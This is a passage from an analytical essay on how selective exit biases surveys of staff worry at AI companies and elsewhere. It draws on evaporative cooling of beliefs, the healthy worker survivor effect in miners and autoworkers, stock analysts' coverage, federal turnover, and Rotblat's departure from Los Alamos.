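Everyone arrives unworried, so the worried share of each entry cohort starts at zero. With unequal exit rates, it rises towards 25% and levels off there, with three unworried members for every worried one. The unworried group shrinks by 15% a year, as 10% leave and 5% become worried. The worried group loses 30% a year but gains 15%, because 5% of a group three times its size joins it. Both groups therefore shrink at the same rate, and the ratio stays the same.

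So selective exit could be happening even if a survey at an AI company found that senior researchers were more worried than new ones. That result would show that experience makes people more worried, or that earlier recruits were more worried when they joined. The figure for senior staff could still be far too low. In the model, a 20-year employee has a 24% chance of being worried, but the chance would be 63% if worried employees left at the same rate as everyone else.

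The shape of the increase is more informative than its direction. In both the first and last columns, one in seven of the whole staff are worried, but with unequal exit the worried share rises quickly and then levels off, while with equal exit it keeps rising. Researchers could distinguish these patterns with a large survey if people had become worried at a constant rate for 20 years. A single serious accident would make the comparison unreliable, because it would alarm many people at once, regardless of when they had joined.

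Worry can also fall with seniority if people differ in how easily they become worried. Suppose that half the recruits will never worry, that the other half become worried at a rate of 10% a year, and that the exit rates are unequal as before. The worried share of a cohort rises to about 15% after eight or nine years, then falls to 9% by the twentieth, because by then most of those who could become worried have done so and left.

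*Simulating the “survivorship” effect in employee satisfaction data over time*, by the analyst Luděk Stehlík (2024), uses this kind of reasoning to explain a puzzle about job satisfaction. Research that followed the same people over time had found that they became less satisfied the longer they stayed with an employer. But in company data from one of Stehlík's readers, new hires were the happiest, and long-serving staff were happier than people in the middle.

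Stehlík simulated 2,000 employees who joined a company together with satisfaction scores between 80 and 100. Over 20 years, each person's score drifted down at its own pace, with some random variation, and some scores hardly fell. The chance of leaving rose as satisfaction fell, reaching 50% a year at a score of 60. The simulation produced a pattern like the reader's. People whose satisfaction fell quickly tended to leave early, so the veterans were mostly people whose satisfaction had never fallen much. Stehlík chose the rates himself and acknowledged that other explanations were possible, so the simulation shows only that selective exit could produce such a pattern.

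### What would reverse the result

Recruitment can cancel the effect of selective exit on the average if the recruits are as worried as the people who left. In the original example, 12 of the 18 engineers who left were worried, so 12 of the 18 replacements would also have to be worried to bring the company of 100 back to 40%. If only 40% of the replacements were worried, as in the original staff, the company's figure would be about 35%, and if none were, it would be 28%.

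A company might well attract worried recruits, for instance by advertising jobs in safety research. Suppose that a third of the recruits in the hiring model arrive worried and then leave at the same 30% rate as other worried staff. A survey would find 29% of staff worried instead of 14%. But 56% of all recruits would be worried at some point before leaving, whether they arrived worried or became so later. Hiring worried recruits therefore raises the share of current staff who are worried but doesn't remove the bias, since the share found by a survey is still about half what it would be if exit rates were equal.

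The bias changes direction only if confident people leave faster. Rival companies might offer them more money, or their worried colleagues might feel obliged to stay and keep watch. If the two exit rates in the hiring model were swapped, so that the unworried left at 30% a year and the worried at 10%, the two results would swap too. A survey would find a third of the staff worried, although only one recruit in seven would ever become worried. Anyone who took the survey as a record of what experience teaches people would overestimate how worried it makes them.

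### When one departure makes the next likelier

In all these examples, one engineer's departure doesn't affect whether others leave, but in practice it might. A worried engineer whose only ally has resigned may decide that she no longer has any influence. By the reasoning about public evils, she would then have lost her main reason to stay.

A group's average worry can fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose five people have worry scores of 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each will leave if their score is more than two points above the group's average. The average is 5, so the person with a score of 10 leaves, which lowers the average to 3.75. The person with a score of 6 was only one point above the original average but is more than two points above the new one, so they leave too. The average falls to 3, and the departures stop because the highest remaining score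 is 4.

The effect can be sizeable in larger groups too. The company in the earlier example began with 40 worried engineers out of 100. If the worried engineers' yearly chance of leaving rose by one percentage point for every point their share had fallen below 40%, 19% of the remaining staff would be worried after three years, compared with 24% without the feedback.

Departures could also raise the average level of worry among the remaining staff. A respected colleague's resignation might alarm people who had never thought much about the danger. The average would rise if this effect were larger than the drop caused by worried people leaving, and fall if it were smaller.

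*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the best-known description of this sort of process. The name comes from a technique physicists use to make a gas extremely cold. They hold the atoms in a trap with an energy barrier a little higher than the average atom can cross. Collisions occasionally give one atom enough energy to escape. That atom takes more than its share of the energy with it, so the remaining atoms are colder on average.

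Yudkowsky wanted to explain why some cults seem to become more fanatical after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with what one has done. A believer who has given away all her property can't bear to think she was wrong, so she convinces herself more firmly that she was right. Yudkowsky suggested that the group could become more fanatical even if no member's belief grew stronger, because the sceptics would be the first to leave. In terms of the Price equation, the dissonance explanation relies on the term for changes of opinion among those who stay, while evaporative cooling starts with the covariance term.

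However, he thought changes of opinion would follow. Once the moderates had gone, undecided members would hear arguments from only one side, and the least fanatical of those remaining would look like the oddball. Research on discussion groups gives this part of the idea some support. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) describes group polarization, in which people who talk among themselves often end up with more extreme versions of the views they started with. If this happened in a company, a staff survey would reflect both the loss of the worried people and the growing confidence of the others.

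Yudkowsky's own examples were informal. After the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand learned of her affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, many left with Branden, and those who remained were reportedly more fanatical than the original group. Yudkowsky also remembered an internet mailing list on which a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of the libertarians left and most of the rest stopped posting. The discussion moved to the left, although the silent libertarians still subscribed. Neither example includes measurements of what people believed before and after, so they can't show how much of the change came from departures.

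### The dispute over the flying-saucer group

To explain who leaves a group first, Yudkowsky drew on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. No saucers came, and early that morning Martin reported a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the psychologists, the believers then kept their faith and began seeking converts as they never had before. Yudkowsky noted that one member had walked out as soon as the saucer failed to appear, and asked whether that person was more likely to have been an average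 believer or a relatively sceptical one.

Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. Kelly, an independent scholar, used notes from Festinger's recently unsealed papers. They show that members tried hard to recruit people, including some visiting teenagers, before the predicted date of the flood. The group broke up soon afterwards. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the spacemen to pick her up physically, and her many later writings don't defend the prophecy.

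The notes also show that the researchers influenced the group they were supposed to observe. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, he pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed and mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it. He then went outside, told her follower Charles Laughead that his faith was wavering, and asked for help. Laughead gave a speech about holding on. Riecken came back in and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Other observers made up mystical experiences that strengthened the members' faith.

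According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a report on Kelly's paper, the observers (the authors and their paid assistants) made up a third of the group. They had a professional reason to stay whatever they believed, so the people left in Martin's house were a poor sample of those whose faith had survived.

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened after the failure. Kelly answers in the paper that the book was about faith in one particular prophecy, and that all three had believed in UFOs before they met. Gulyas also thought the study's flaws weakened the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposed. Many later experiments support the theory, so self-persuasion could still explain confidence among staff, even if Martin's followers are a bad example of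 it.

The dispute weakens Martin's group as an example of evaporative cooling, though parts of the story still fit. Kelly points out that the 1956 book describes several people drifting away. A new follower, called Manya in the book, went out for a drink with her boyfriend after the first disappointment and never came back, and a few others left before the final deadline. This is consistent with the less committed leaving first. But if Kelly is right, the committed members didn't then become a smaller and more fanatical group, because they dispersed too. The covariance formula is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on any of this. The further claim that departures make the people who stay more extreme does need evidence, and Martin's group no longer provides it.

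Yudkowsky's broader premise, that cults often come back stronger after a failed prophecy, is also in doubt. One of his examples was the Jehovah's Witnesses, who expected Armageddon in 1975, but Kelly cites a study of Dutch Witnesses which found that the failure hurt their recruitment. In a separate review, Kelly re-examined five groups that the religious scholar J. Gordon Melton had cited as survivors of failed prophecies. Two had fallen apart immediately, one had lost many of its members, and nobody could establish what had happened to another. Kelly blames part of the mistake on survivorship bias, because researchers can more easily find the cults that still exist.

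## Two fields where the effect has been measured

Researchers in two other fields have much better records than the psychologists had of Martin's followers. Epidemiologists who study dangerous workplaces can use cancer registries and death certificates to trace people who quit. Finance researchers can compare stock analysts' forecasts with the profits companies later report, even when some analysts have stopped following the company.

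### Workers who leave because they are ill

If factory dust damages workers' lungs and the worst affected leave, a doctor who examines the current workforce will find fairly healthy lungs and may decide that the dust is safe. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker survivor effect. They distinguish it from the healthy hire effect, which arises because employers hire people fitter than the general public. Comparing workers with one another instead of with the public removes the hire effect but not the survivor effect.

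Knight, Ehrlich and colleagues (2015), in *Trends in silicosis prevalence and the healthy worker effect among gold miners*, examined the chest X-rays of 11,557 black miners working in South Africa between 2004 and 2009 for silicosis, the lung scarring caused by silica dust. After adjustment for age, about 6% of the miners had it, compared with 5% in a large survey from 1984, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet autopsies on miners showed silicosis in about 24% of cases in 2000–2007, up from about 5% in 1984.

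The miners' employment records suggest an explanation. Over the next two to three years, miners with silicosis but not tuberculosis left at about one and a half times the rate of those with neither, allowing for age and years in the industry. Some were probably too ill to work. Others may have had no choice, because South African law bars miners with both diseases from dusty jobs.

These departure rates are better evidence of the effect than the autopsies. Most of the autopsies were on men who died while still working in the mines, so the early departure of sick miners should have lowered that figure too. Studies of former miners found silicosis in 22% to 36% of them, but long exposure, rather than the departure of sick miners, may explain much of the gap between them and the workforce as a whole. A survey in 2000 of older miners who were still working, with an average of nearly 22 years'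 service, found silicosis in 18% to 20%.

### The autoworkers

In *Assessment of the healthy worker survivor effect in cancer studies*, Garcia, Picciotto and colleagues set out three conditions for the effect. Leaving work must change a person's later exposure, people who leave must have a different risk of disease from those who stay, and past exposure must make people more likely to leave. They tested these conditions on 31,485 people who had worked at three General Motors plants in Michigan, where many breathed in metalworking fluids, the coolants and lubricants for cutting and grinding metal.

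The first condition almost always holds, because people who have left the plant no longer breathe its air. The researchers assumed they didn't find similar work elsewhere. To test the second, the team used a state registry that recorded 1,739 cancers among these workers between 1985 and 1994. Men who had left were no more likely than men still at work to develop cancer overall. But leaving by the age of 50 predicted a higher risk, both overall and for each cancer examined. This makes sense because illness is a more likely reason for stopping work at 45 than at 62, when most people who stop are retiring.

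The evidence for the third condition is weaker. Men with the highest exposure to synthetic fluids left work 8% faster than unexposed men. For oil-based fluids, men with a little exposure left 13% faster than unexposed men, but the most heavily exposed left only 3% faster, which could be chance. People can build up a heavy dose only by staying for years, so the heavily exposed group may already have consisted of survivors. The estimates for women were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The researchers also had no record of why anyone left, so they had to treat layoffs as voluntary.

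### Why the usual adjustment fails

Statisticians usually deal with a distortion by comparing similar people. If exposed workers smoke more than others, for example, statisticians compare exposed smokers with unexposed smokers. The same approach here would compare people still at work with each other, and leavers with other leavers. But exposure itself affects who is still at work, so these comparisons are distorted too.

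In a hypothetical example, 100 people work in a dusty workshop and 100 in a clean one, and half of each group are frail. In clean air, 40% of the frail workers and 20% of the robust ones would die over the next 20 years. A short spell in the dust adds five percentage points to both figures. Researchers who follow everyone will find 35 deaths among workers from the dusty workshop and 30 among those from the clean one. But if 40 frail workers soon leave the dusty workshop, only ten leave the clean one, and all the robust workers stay, then 28% of those who stay in the dusty workshop die, compared with 29% of those who stay in the clean one. The comparison no longer shows the harm, because five in six of the workers who stay in the dusty workshop are robust, compared with five in nine in the clean one.

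Ignoring employment status doesn't solve the problem either, at least when researchers add up each person's exposure over a career. Sick people who leave early accumulate less exposure than healthy people who stay, so a harmful substance can seem to do little damage, or even to protect people.

In the 1980s, James Robins developed a family of techniques called g-methods to deal with this. They treat a career as a series of yearly exposures instead of one total. In g-estimation, researchers guess how much exposure shortens life and use the guess to calculate how long each worker would have lived without any. Then, among people who were at work in a given year and had similar histories up to that point, they compare the calculated lifespans of those who were exposed that year and those who weren't. If the guess is right, the two groups' averages should match. If they don't, the researchers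 try another guess. The method uses employment status to decide whom to compare each year, but it still counts deaths that happen after people leave.

The choice of method can change the result. *A Comparison of Standard Methods With G-estimation of Accelerated Failure-time Models*, by Chevrier, Picciotto and Eisen, applied g-estimation to the autoworkers. According to Garcia and colleagues, g-estimation linked oil-based fluids to deaths from lung and prostate cancer, while standard methods showed no link.

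*Healthy worker hire and survivor effects* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) found a bigger difference among 93,918 South Koreans who worked with medical X-rays. With standard regression, men whose total dose exceeded one millisievert died at 1.26 times the rate of other men, a difference that could have been due to chance. With g-estimation, the figure was 2.55. Radiation may not account for all of that larger figure, because one millisievert is less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. Something else about the exposed men or their jobs may explain part of it. The two methods also estimate slightly different quantities.

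Few researchers use these techniques. Park, Yuk and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding and the healthy worker survivor effect*, reviewed 16 studies of medical radiation workers and rated them all as high quality. Only three tried to deal with the survivor effect, and none used a g-method.

### When the records stop at the factory gate

A pollster who surveys current staff has less information than any of these researchers, because the payroll doesn't show what happened to people after they left. Picciotto, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Healthy worker survivor bias*, tested how much this matters. They analyzed full records for 38,672 of the Michigan autoworkers, then repeated the analysis without any data from after each worker left. The table shows the estimated death rate after five years of exposure to oil-based fluids, relative to no exposure.

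| Cause of death | Full records | Records end when people leave |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 1.09 | 0.79 |

The fluids appeared harmful in the full records but harmless or even beneficial in the shortened ones. The shortened records covered nearly two-thirds of the years in the full data but only 1,617 of the 9,427 deaths, because most of those who died had already stopped working.

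Both columns come from g-estimation, so a better statistical method didn't make up for the missing people. Picciotto and colleagues also gave extra weight to stayers who resembled the leavers in age, sex, race, plant and past exposure. This didn't help, probably because two workers who matched on all of these could still differ in their health. One might have left because of angina, for instance. The weights could have worked if the researchers had known about such illnesses. Similarly, a pollster who knew the leavers' ages and job titles would still need to know how worried they had been.

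The bias doesn't always make a hazard look smaller. Among the Korean women, g-estimation lowered the relative death rate from 2.12 to 0.72, although both figures are very uncertain. Lee, Jeong and Kim (2025), in *Component Associations of the Healthy Worker Survivor Bias in Medical Radiation Workers*, traced the difference between the sexes to the third condition. Exposed men left slightly faster than other men, but exposed women left 18% more slowly than other women. Lee, Jeong and Kim suggest that many women left for reasons unrelated to radiation, such as childcare. Such departures would tend to hide a link between exposure and leaving rather than reverse it, unless women in low-exposure jobs were the most likely to leave for those reasons. Researchers can't assume that the bias in a new workforce will run in the usual direction.

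### Analysts who stop covering a company

Stock analysts resemble worried engineers more closely than sick miners do, because analysts and engineers report opinions, whereas silicosis is a physical condition. Analysts work for brokers, forecast companies' earnings, and recommend that investors buy, hold or sell the shares. Their forecasts tend to be too high. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, proposed that analysts give their honest opinion of companies they like and avoid giving one of companies they don't, which would make forecasts too high on average even if no analyst exaggerated.

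*The Trouble with Good News* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997) describes data on 523 analysts at 129 brokers, who followed 3,774 companies. It compares companies that an analyst had just started to cover with those the analyst continued to cover and those the analyst dropped. Newly added companies went on to earn the highest return on equity (profit relative to the shareholders' stake), followed by companies with continuing coverage, dropped companies, and companies that none of the analysts covered. So the analysts' choices about which companies to cover contained information about how those companies would do.

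The pattern of errors also suggests that analysts weren't simply promoting their new picks. *Why the Stock Market May Underweight Bad News* (Scherbina, 2002) notes that McNichols and O'Brien found less upward bias in forecasts for newly added companies than in the last forecasts for companies that analysts later dropped. If analysts had been exaggerating to promote new companies, we would expect the opposite. The last forecasts for dropped companies were too optimistic because analysts often stopped publishing before putting the bad news into a forecast. Analysts were also slower to deliver bad news about companies they kept, with a median gap of 98 days for upgrades and 127 for downgrades.

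McNichols suggested several motives for keeping quiet. Any client can buy a share that an analyst recommends, but only clients who already own a share are likely to act on advice to sell it, so good news brings in more commission. Analysts also depend on company managers for information, and their employers hope to sell those managers investment-banking services.

Published forecasts can be too high on average even when every analyst is honest. In an invented example, five analysts privately expect a company to earn 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 cents a share, and it earns 100. If those who expect less than 95 cents don't publish, the three published forecasts average 110. The covariance formula for staff departures gives the same answer when each analyst's chance of publishing replaces an engineer's chance of staying.

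The error grows with disagreement. If the five had expected 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 cents, the published average would have been 120. Scherbina found this pattern in American forecasts from 1983 to 2000. She sorted shares into five groups by how much the published forecasts differed a year before the company's financial year ended. The forecasts were most inflated where analysts disagreed most, and those forecasts also fell furthest as the year went on. If staff surveys work the same way, widely scattered answers from current staff would be a reason to suspect that the missing people were more worried than those who answered. But disagreement is only indirect evidence that analysts stayed silent, because they can also exaggerate with less risk of being caught when earnings are hard to predict.

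Scherbina's later paper, *Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance* (2008), measured silence more directly, using the proportion of analysts who had stopped revising their annual forecasts for a company. A high proportion predicted disappointing earnings and a fall in the share price around the announcement. *Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016) found something similar with the amount of coverage. Shares in companies with unusually many analysts beat those with unusually few by about 0.8 percentage points a month. The fourth premise about worried insiders, that the views of those who leave carry information, therefore holds for analysts, since investors who noticed the silence could have made money from it.

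### Honest selection or deliberate distortion

The rival explanation is that analysts say things they don't believe in order to please clients or company managers. The difference matters because fines might stop deliberate distortion but wouldn't fix the bias that results when honest analysts cover only the companies they like.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, found a way to test whether overoptimistic analysts believe what they publish. Analysts issue both recommendations and earnings forecasts. Small investors tended to follow the recommendations literally and ignore changes in the forecasts, while large investors discounted the recommendations and traded on the forecasts. An analyst who honestly thinks too highly of a company should be too optimistic in both. One who wants to please its managers might publish a glowing recommendation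 for the small investors but keep the earnings forecast low, which also lets the managers announce that they have beaten it.

The second pattern appeared among affiliated analysts, whose employers had helped the companies they covered sell shares or bonds. They gave more favourable recommendations than other analysts but lower earnings forecasts, and those with the most optimistic recommendations tended to have the most pessimistic forecasts. They also waited an average of 43 days longer than other analysts before changing a recommendation, although they updated their forecasts just as quickly. Unaffiliated analysts with more optimistic recommendations tended to have more optimistic forecasts too, as honest selection predicts.

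So both explanations seem partly right, and deliberate distortion seems to matter most where the conflict of interest is strongest. The test can't show how much each contributes to the overall optimism, because Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared each analyst's optimism with the average of other published opinions. If pessimists had already stopped publishing their opinions, that average was itself too high.

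Analysts may also keep quiet about good news. Washington University in St. Louis describes research by Philip Berger, Chad Ham and Zachary Kaplan on 8,860 analysts over 71 quarters. The analysts were more likely to lower their forecasts of current earnings than to raise them (19.5% against 13%), but more likely to raise their share-price targets and forecasts of later earnings than to lower them (11.2% against 9.3%). Companies whose price targets had gone up were the most likely to meet or beat the earnings forecasts. This suggests that analysts expected good news and left it out of those forecasts, so a missing opinion isn't always a pessimistic one.

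The method might work for staff too. If researchers could compare what the same engineers said publicly and anonymously, a large gap would suggest that they were hiding their worries. Matching answers would make it more likely that worried colleagues had left or that the engineers were sincerely confident.

### What nobody can look up afterwards

Epidemiologists and finance researchers could measure these biases because they eventually learned the actual outcomes. Michigan recorded autoworkers' cancers even after the workers had left General Motors, and companies announced their earnings even after analysts had stopped covering them.

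When a feared catastrophe hasn't happened, researchers can find former staff and ask how worried they are, but they can't check who was right. Scherbina could learn what silence usually meant by comparing it with results at thousands of companies over many years. Nobody has a comparable record for resignations over a disaster that may happen once or never.

Waiting for an accident doesn't settle the question quickly either. Suppose an engineer who resigned puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year, while a colleague who stayed puts it at 0.01%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% if the first is right and 99.9% if the second is. Ten years without a disaster are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely if the colleague is right, which is slight evidence for the lower estimate, even though the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

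An analyst who drops one company also still has a job and other companies to follow, while an engineer who leaves her field may lose her career. Analysts may therefore go quiet over doubts that wouldn't make an engineer resign, so how often they go quiet is a poor guide to how often worried engineers leave.

Smaller failures, such as cracked pipework and electrical fires, offer a partial check. They happen often enough for researchers to compare the predictions of staff who stayed and those who left, as long as someone wrote the predictions down beforehand. But an engineer who predicts cracks well may be no better than her colleagues at judging how likely several rare failures are to happen together.

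## Whether alarmed people leave more often than their colleagues

Researchers could show that miners with silicosis left faster than healthy miners because X-rays had identified the sick men while they were still at work. No comparable test exists for alarm, and employers rarely ask their staff about it and then track who quits. The evidence for the first premise, that alarm makes insiders more likely to leave, therefore comes mostly from related attitudes, such as unhappiness with a job or disagreement with the people in charge.

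### How well unhappiness predicts quitting

Psychologists have often asked employees how they feel about their work and then checked months later who had left. *Job Satisfaction, Organizational Commitment, Turnover Intention, and Turnover* (Tett and Meyer, 1993) pooled the results of 155 studies. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, leaving had a correlation of −0.25 with job satisfaction, −0.33 with commitment to the organisation and 0.45 with a stated intention to quit. *Surveying the forest* (Rubenstein, Eberly and colleagues, 2017), a larger and more recent analysis, found that leaving had a correlation of −0.28 with satisfaction and −0.29 with commitment.

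Unhappy people leave more often, but plenty of them stay, and so do many who say they intend to go. The raw correlations are even weaker. Tett and Meyer corrected theirs for imprecise questionnaires and for the fact that leaving is a yes-or-no event, and before that correction the correlation between satisfaction and leaving was about −0.16.

Commitment is probably the closest of these attitudes to alarm, because psychologists define it partly as believing in the organisation's goals. An engineer who thinks her company shouldn't be building its product would score low. But some of the correlation between commitment and leaving may come from how commitment is measured. The raw correlation was −0.24 with the standard 15-item questionnaire but only −0.13 with a nine-item version, and several researchers suspect that the six missing items measure whether people plan to quit.

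The covariance formula for staff departures shows how much bias such correlations would produce. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the standard deviations, or spreads, of the two quantities. If a share *m* of the staff stay, the standard deviation of staying is √(*m*(1 − *m*)). Dividing the covariance by *m* then gives the change in average opinion as

*r* × *σ* × √((1 − *m*)/*m*),

where *r* is the correlation between worry and staying, and *σ* is the standard deviation of worry.

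Suppose that 40% of a company's staff are worried, that 20% of all staff leave in a year, and that worry is as closely tied to leaving as dissatisfaction is, so that *r* is −0.16. Then *σ* is √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49, and the last term is √(0.2/0.8), or 0.5. The worried share falls by 0.16 × 0.49 × 0.5, which is about four percentage points, to 36%. In this example, 28% of the worried staff leave, compared with 15% of the others. So a correlation that sounds weak can mean one group leaves at nearly twice the rate of the other. If those rates lasted five years and nobody joined or changed their mind, the worried share would fall to 22%.

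But an engineer can be alarmed about what her work will lead to and still enjoy it. Suppose that alarm makes people leave only by making them unhappy at work, and that the correlation between alarm and unhappiness is 0.3 (an invented figure). The correlation between alarm and leaving would then be 0.3 × 0.16, or about 0.05. The worried share would fall by one percentage point in the first year and reach 34% after five years, instead of 22%. If alarm also made people leave directly, the bias would be larger.

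### Unhappiness that builds up, and sudden shocks

The timing of the questionnaire also matters, because attitudes change while people are in a job. In *Time and job satisfaction*, Dobrow Riza, Ganzach and Liu (2015) used two American surveys that followed 21,670 people for up to 29 years. They compared each person's answers with that person's earlier answers about the same employer, so the departure of unhappy colleagues couldn't make satisfaction appear to rise. Satisfaction fell by about 0.02 points a year on a four-point scale, and rose again when people moved to another employer.

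That decline is slow, only a fifth of a point in ten years, and it averages people who became less satisfied with their jobs with people who didn't. Dobrow Riza and colleagues cite several shorter studies of new employees in which satisfaction dropped over the first year among those who went on to leave but hardly changed among those who stayed. A survey on the first day might have found little difference between the two groups, while one taken after the departures would have found mostly contented people.

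Workforce reported that in surveys by the consultant David Sirota's firm, satisfaction averaged 80 out of 100 among employees with about six months' service, 69 among those with one to five years, and 68 among those with six to ten. Sirota thought the real decline was steeper, because many unhappy employees had left and no longer appeared in the figures.

In 1994 the management researchers Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell proposed that many people quit after a "shock", a jarring event that makes them think about leaving, rather than through slow disenchantment. *One Hundred Years of Employee Turnover Theory and Research* gives the example of a boss who presses a subordinate to commit a crime. This clashes with the employee's values, and she may quit even if she wasn't unhappy before. The Browns Ferry fire seems to have been such a shock for Gregory Minor, although he took nearly a year to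 resign.

Hom and colleagues conclude that shocks cause more departures than dissatisfaction does. If so, the correlations for satisfaction could understate how readily an alarming event makes people leave. But they warn that the evidence comes mainly from interviews with people who had already quit. Someone who went through the same event and stayed wouldn't be in the sample, so the interviews can show that shocks precede many resignations, but not how often a shock leads to one.

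In *Job Hazards and Worker Quit Rates* (1979), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that American workers in hazardous jobs were more likely to quit. He argued that people take such jobs without knowing the full risk and leave as they learn about it. This is what the first premise predicts, but these workers could escape the danger by quitting. Nobody can escape one of Hirschman's public evils that way, so his result may not apply to people who fear a catastrophe.

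### Civil servants under a president they oppose

American civil servants are a better comparison, because many of them have to carry out policies they think harmful, and the government keeps good records of who leaves. Bolton, De Figueiredo and Lewis (2018), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, studied career staff from 1988 to 2011, a period with four changes of president. Career staff keep their jobs when the presidency changes hands. The data cover 3.5 million employees, according to NBER's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*.

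Most federal employees stayed even when a new president's outlook clashed with their agency's. According to Vanderbilt University (2017), 6.2% of federal employees leave in an average year, and this rose only to 6.6% in the clashing agencies after an election. Among the roughly 7,000 top career managers, the rate rose more, from 8% to 10.2% in those agencies. Bolton and colleagues estimate that political factors raised senior departures by 30.9% in some agencies over a president's first three years.

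An increase of nearly a third in the departure rate changes the balance of opinion only slightly. Suppose 40% of a group of senior managers oppose the president and leave at 10.2% a year, while the rest leave at 8%. After three years, opponents still make up 38% of those who remain. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, since an agency that clashes with the new president also employs people who like the president. If half its managers liked the president and left at the usual 8%, the other half must have left at 12.4% to produce the 10.2% average. Even at that rate, opponents would fall from 40% to about 37% in three years.

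*Study finds the cost of partisanship among federal workers* (2021) describes work by the economists Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, who could look at individuals instead of agencies because they matched personnel records with voter registrations. Political appointees came and went with their party, as expected, but career civil servants did not. Disagreement showed in their work instead, with cost overruns on federal contracts about 8% higher when the official in charge belonged to the party that had lost the White House.

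One possible reason senior managers are the exception is that they lose the most influence. The formal model in *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2015) divides officials into "zealots", who care mainly about policy, and those who don't. In the model, when a president makes policy from the White House, zealots often quit rather than carry out decisions they dislike. This fits the prediction from Hirschman's theory that people leave when they stop believing they can make a difference.

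Chicago Booth's *Why Senior Civil Servants Quit When the White House Changes Hands* reports that upper-level staff who weren't yet managers became less likely to leave in the first year after an election. The researchers guess that these employees saw their bosses leaving and hoped to fill the vacancies.

Civil servants also know that another election is coming, so an official who dislikes a president can wait out a four-year term. An engineer who thinks reactors are too dangerous has no such date to wait for, so we might expect more people to leave over alarm about a technology than over politics. But a disaffected official can often do similar work for a state government or a consultancy, while someone who gives up on a whole technology may have nowhere comparable to go.

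### Do organisations lose their misfits?

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987 that organisations become more uniform over time through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them, employers choose applicants who resemble their existing staff, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Schneider thought the result could be dangerous, because an organisation full of similar people may not notice that the world around it has changed.

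In the best-known test, from 1998, Schneider and three colleagues examined personality questionnaires from about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation resembled one another more than chance would explain. This supports the prediction about uniformity, but the managers answered only once, so nobody could tell whether the misfits had left or had never been hired.

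Studies that tested whether people who fit poorly in an organisation are more likely to leave it have found a weak effect. Amy Kristof-Brown, Ryan Zimmerman and Erin Johnson pooled studies of how well people fitted their organisations, mainly in values, and reported in 2005 that good fit had a correlation of −0.35 with intending to quit but only −0.14 with actually quitting. Susan Jackson and colleagues found in 1991 that top management teams at 93 bank holding companies lost more members when the members differed more in characteristics such as age and education. That is also consistent with the theory, but differences in age and education are very different from disagreements about risk.

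If Schneider is right, alarm makes people leave only where it is unusual. At a company where most engineers were worried, the confident ones would fit in poorly and tend to leave, making the remaining staff more worried on average. Most engineers at nuclear vendors in the 1970s presumably weren't worried, but most members of a safety team inside an AI company might be.

Departures can also change the people who stay. Workplace research is better evidence of this than the flying-saucer group, which was once thought to show it. Hom and colleagues describe research from the 1980s in which David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter found that people in similar positions in their workplace's communication network tended to quit in clusters. Yet employees who stayed after close contacts quit tended to become more positive about their jobs, perhaps because they needed to justify staying. A resignation could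 therefore take one worried person off the staff and also make her friends who stay less worried.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, is the most famous case of a scientist leaving a weapons project on principle. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote some 40 years later, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. But he stayed for another nine months, and asked to leave only when it became evident, towards the end of the year, that the Germans had given up their own bomb.

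Rotblat's request to leave alarmed the security staff. The intelligence chief produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily refute them because the agents had invented conversations and given them dates, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. According to the New York Review of Books, officials threatened to arrest him if he did. They settled on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

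Rotblat wondered why so few others had left, given that many had joined for the same reason he had. He talked to colleagues before he left and long after, and heard several explanations. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct, and these scientists thought the time to argue about using the bomb was after the test. Others believed it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off the argument until peace. Some agreed with Rotblat that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He wrote that all of these scientists belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

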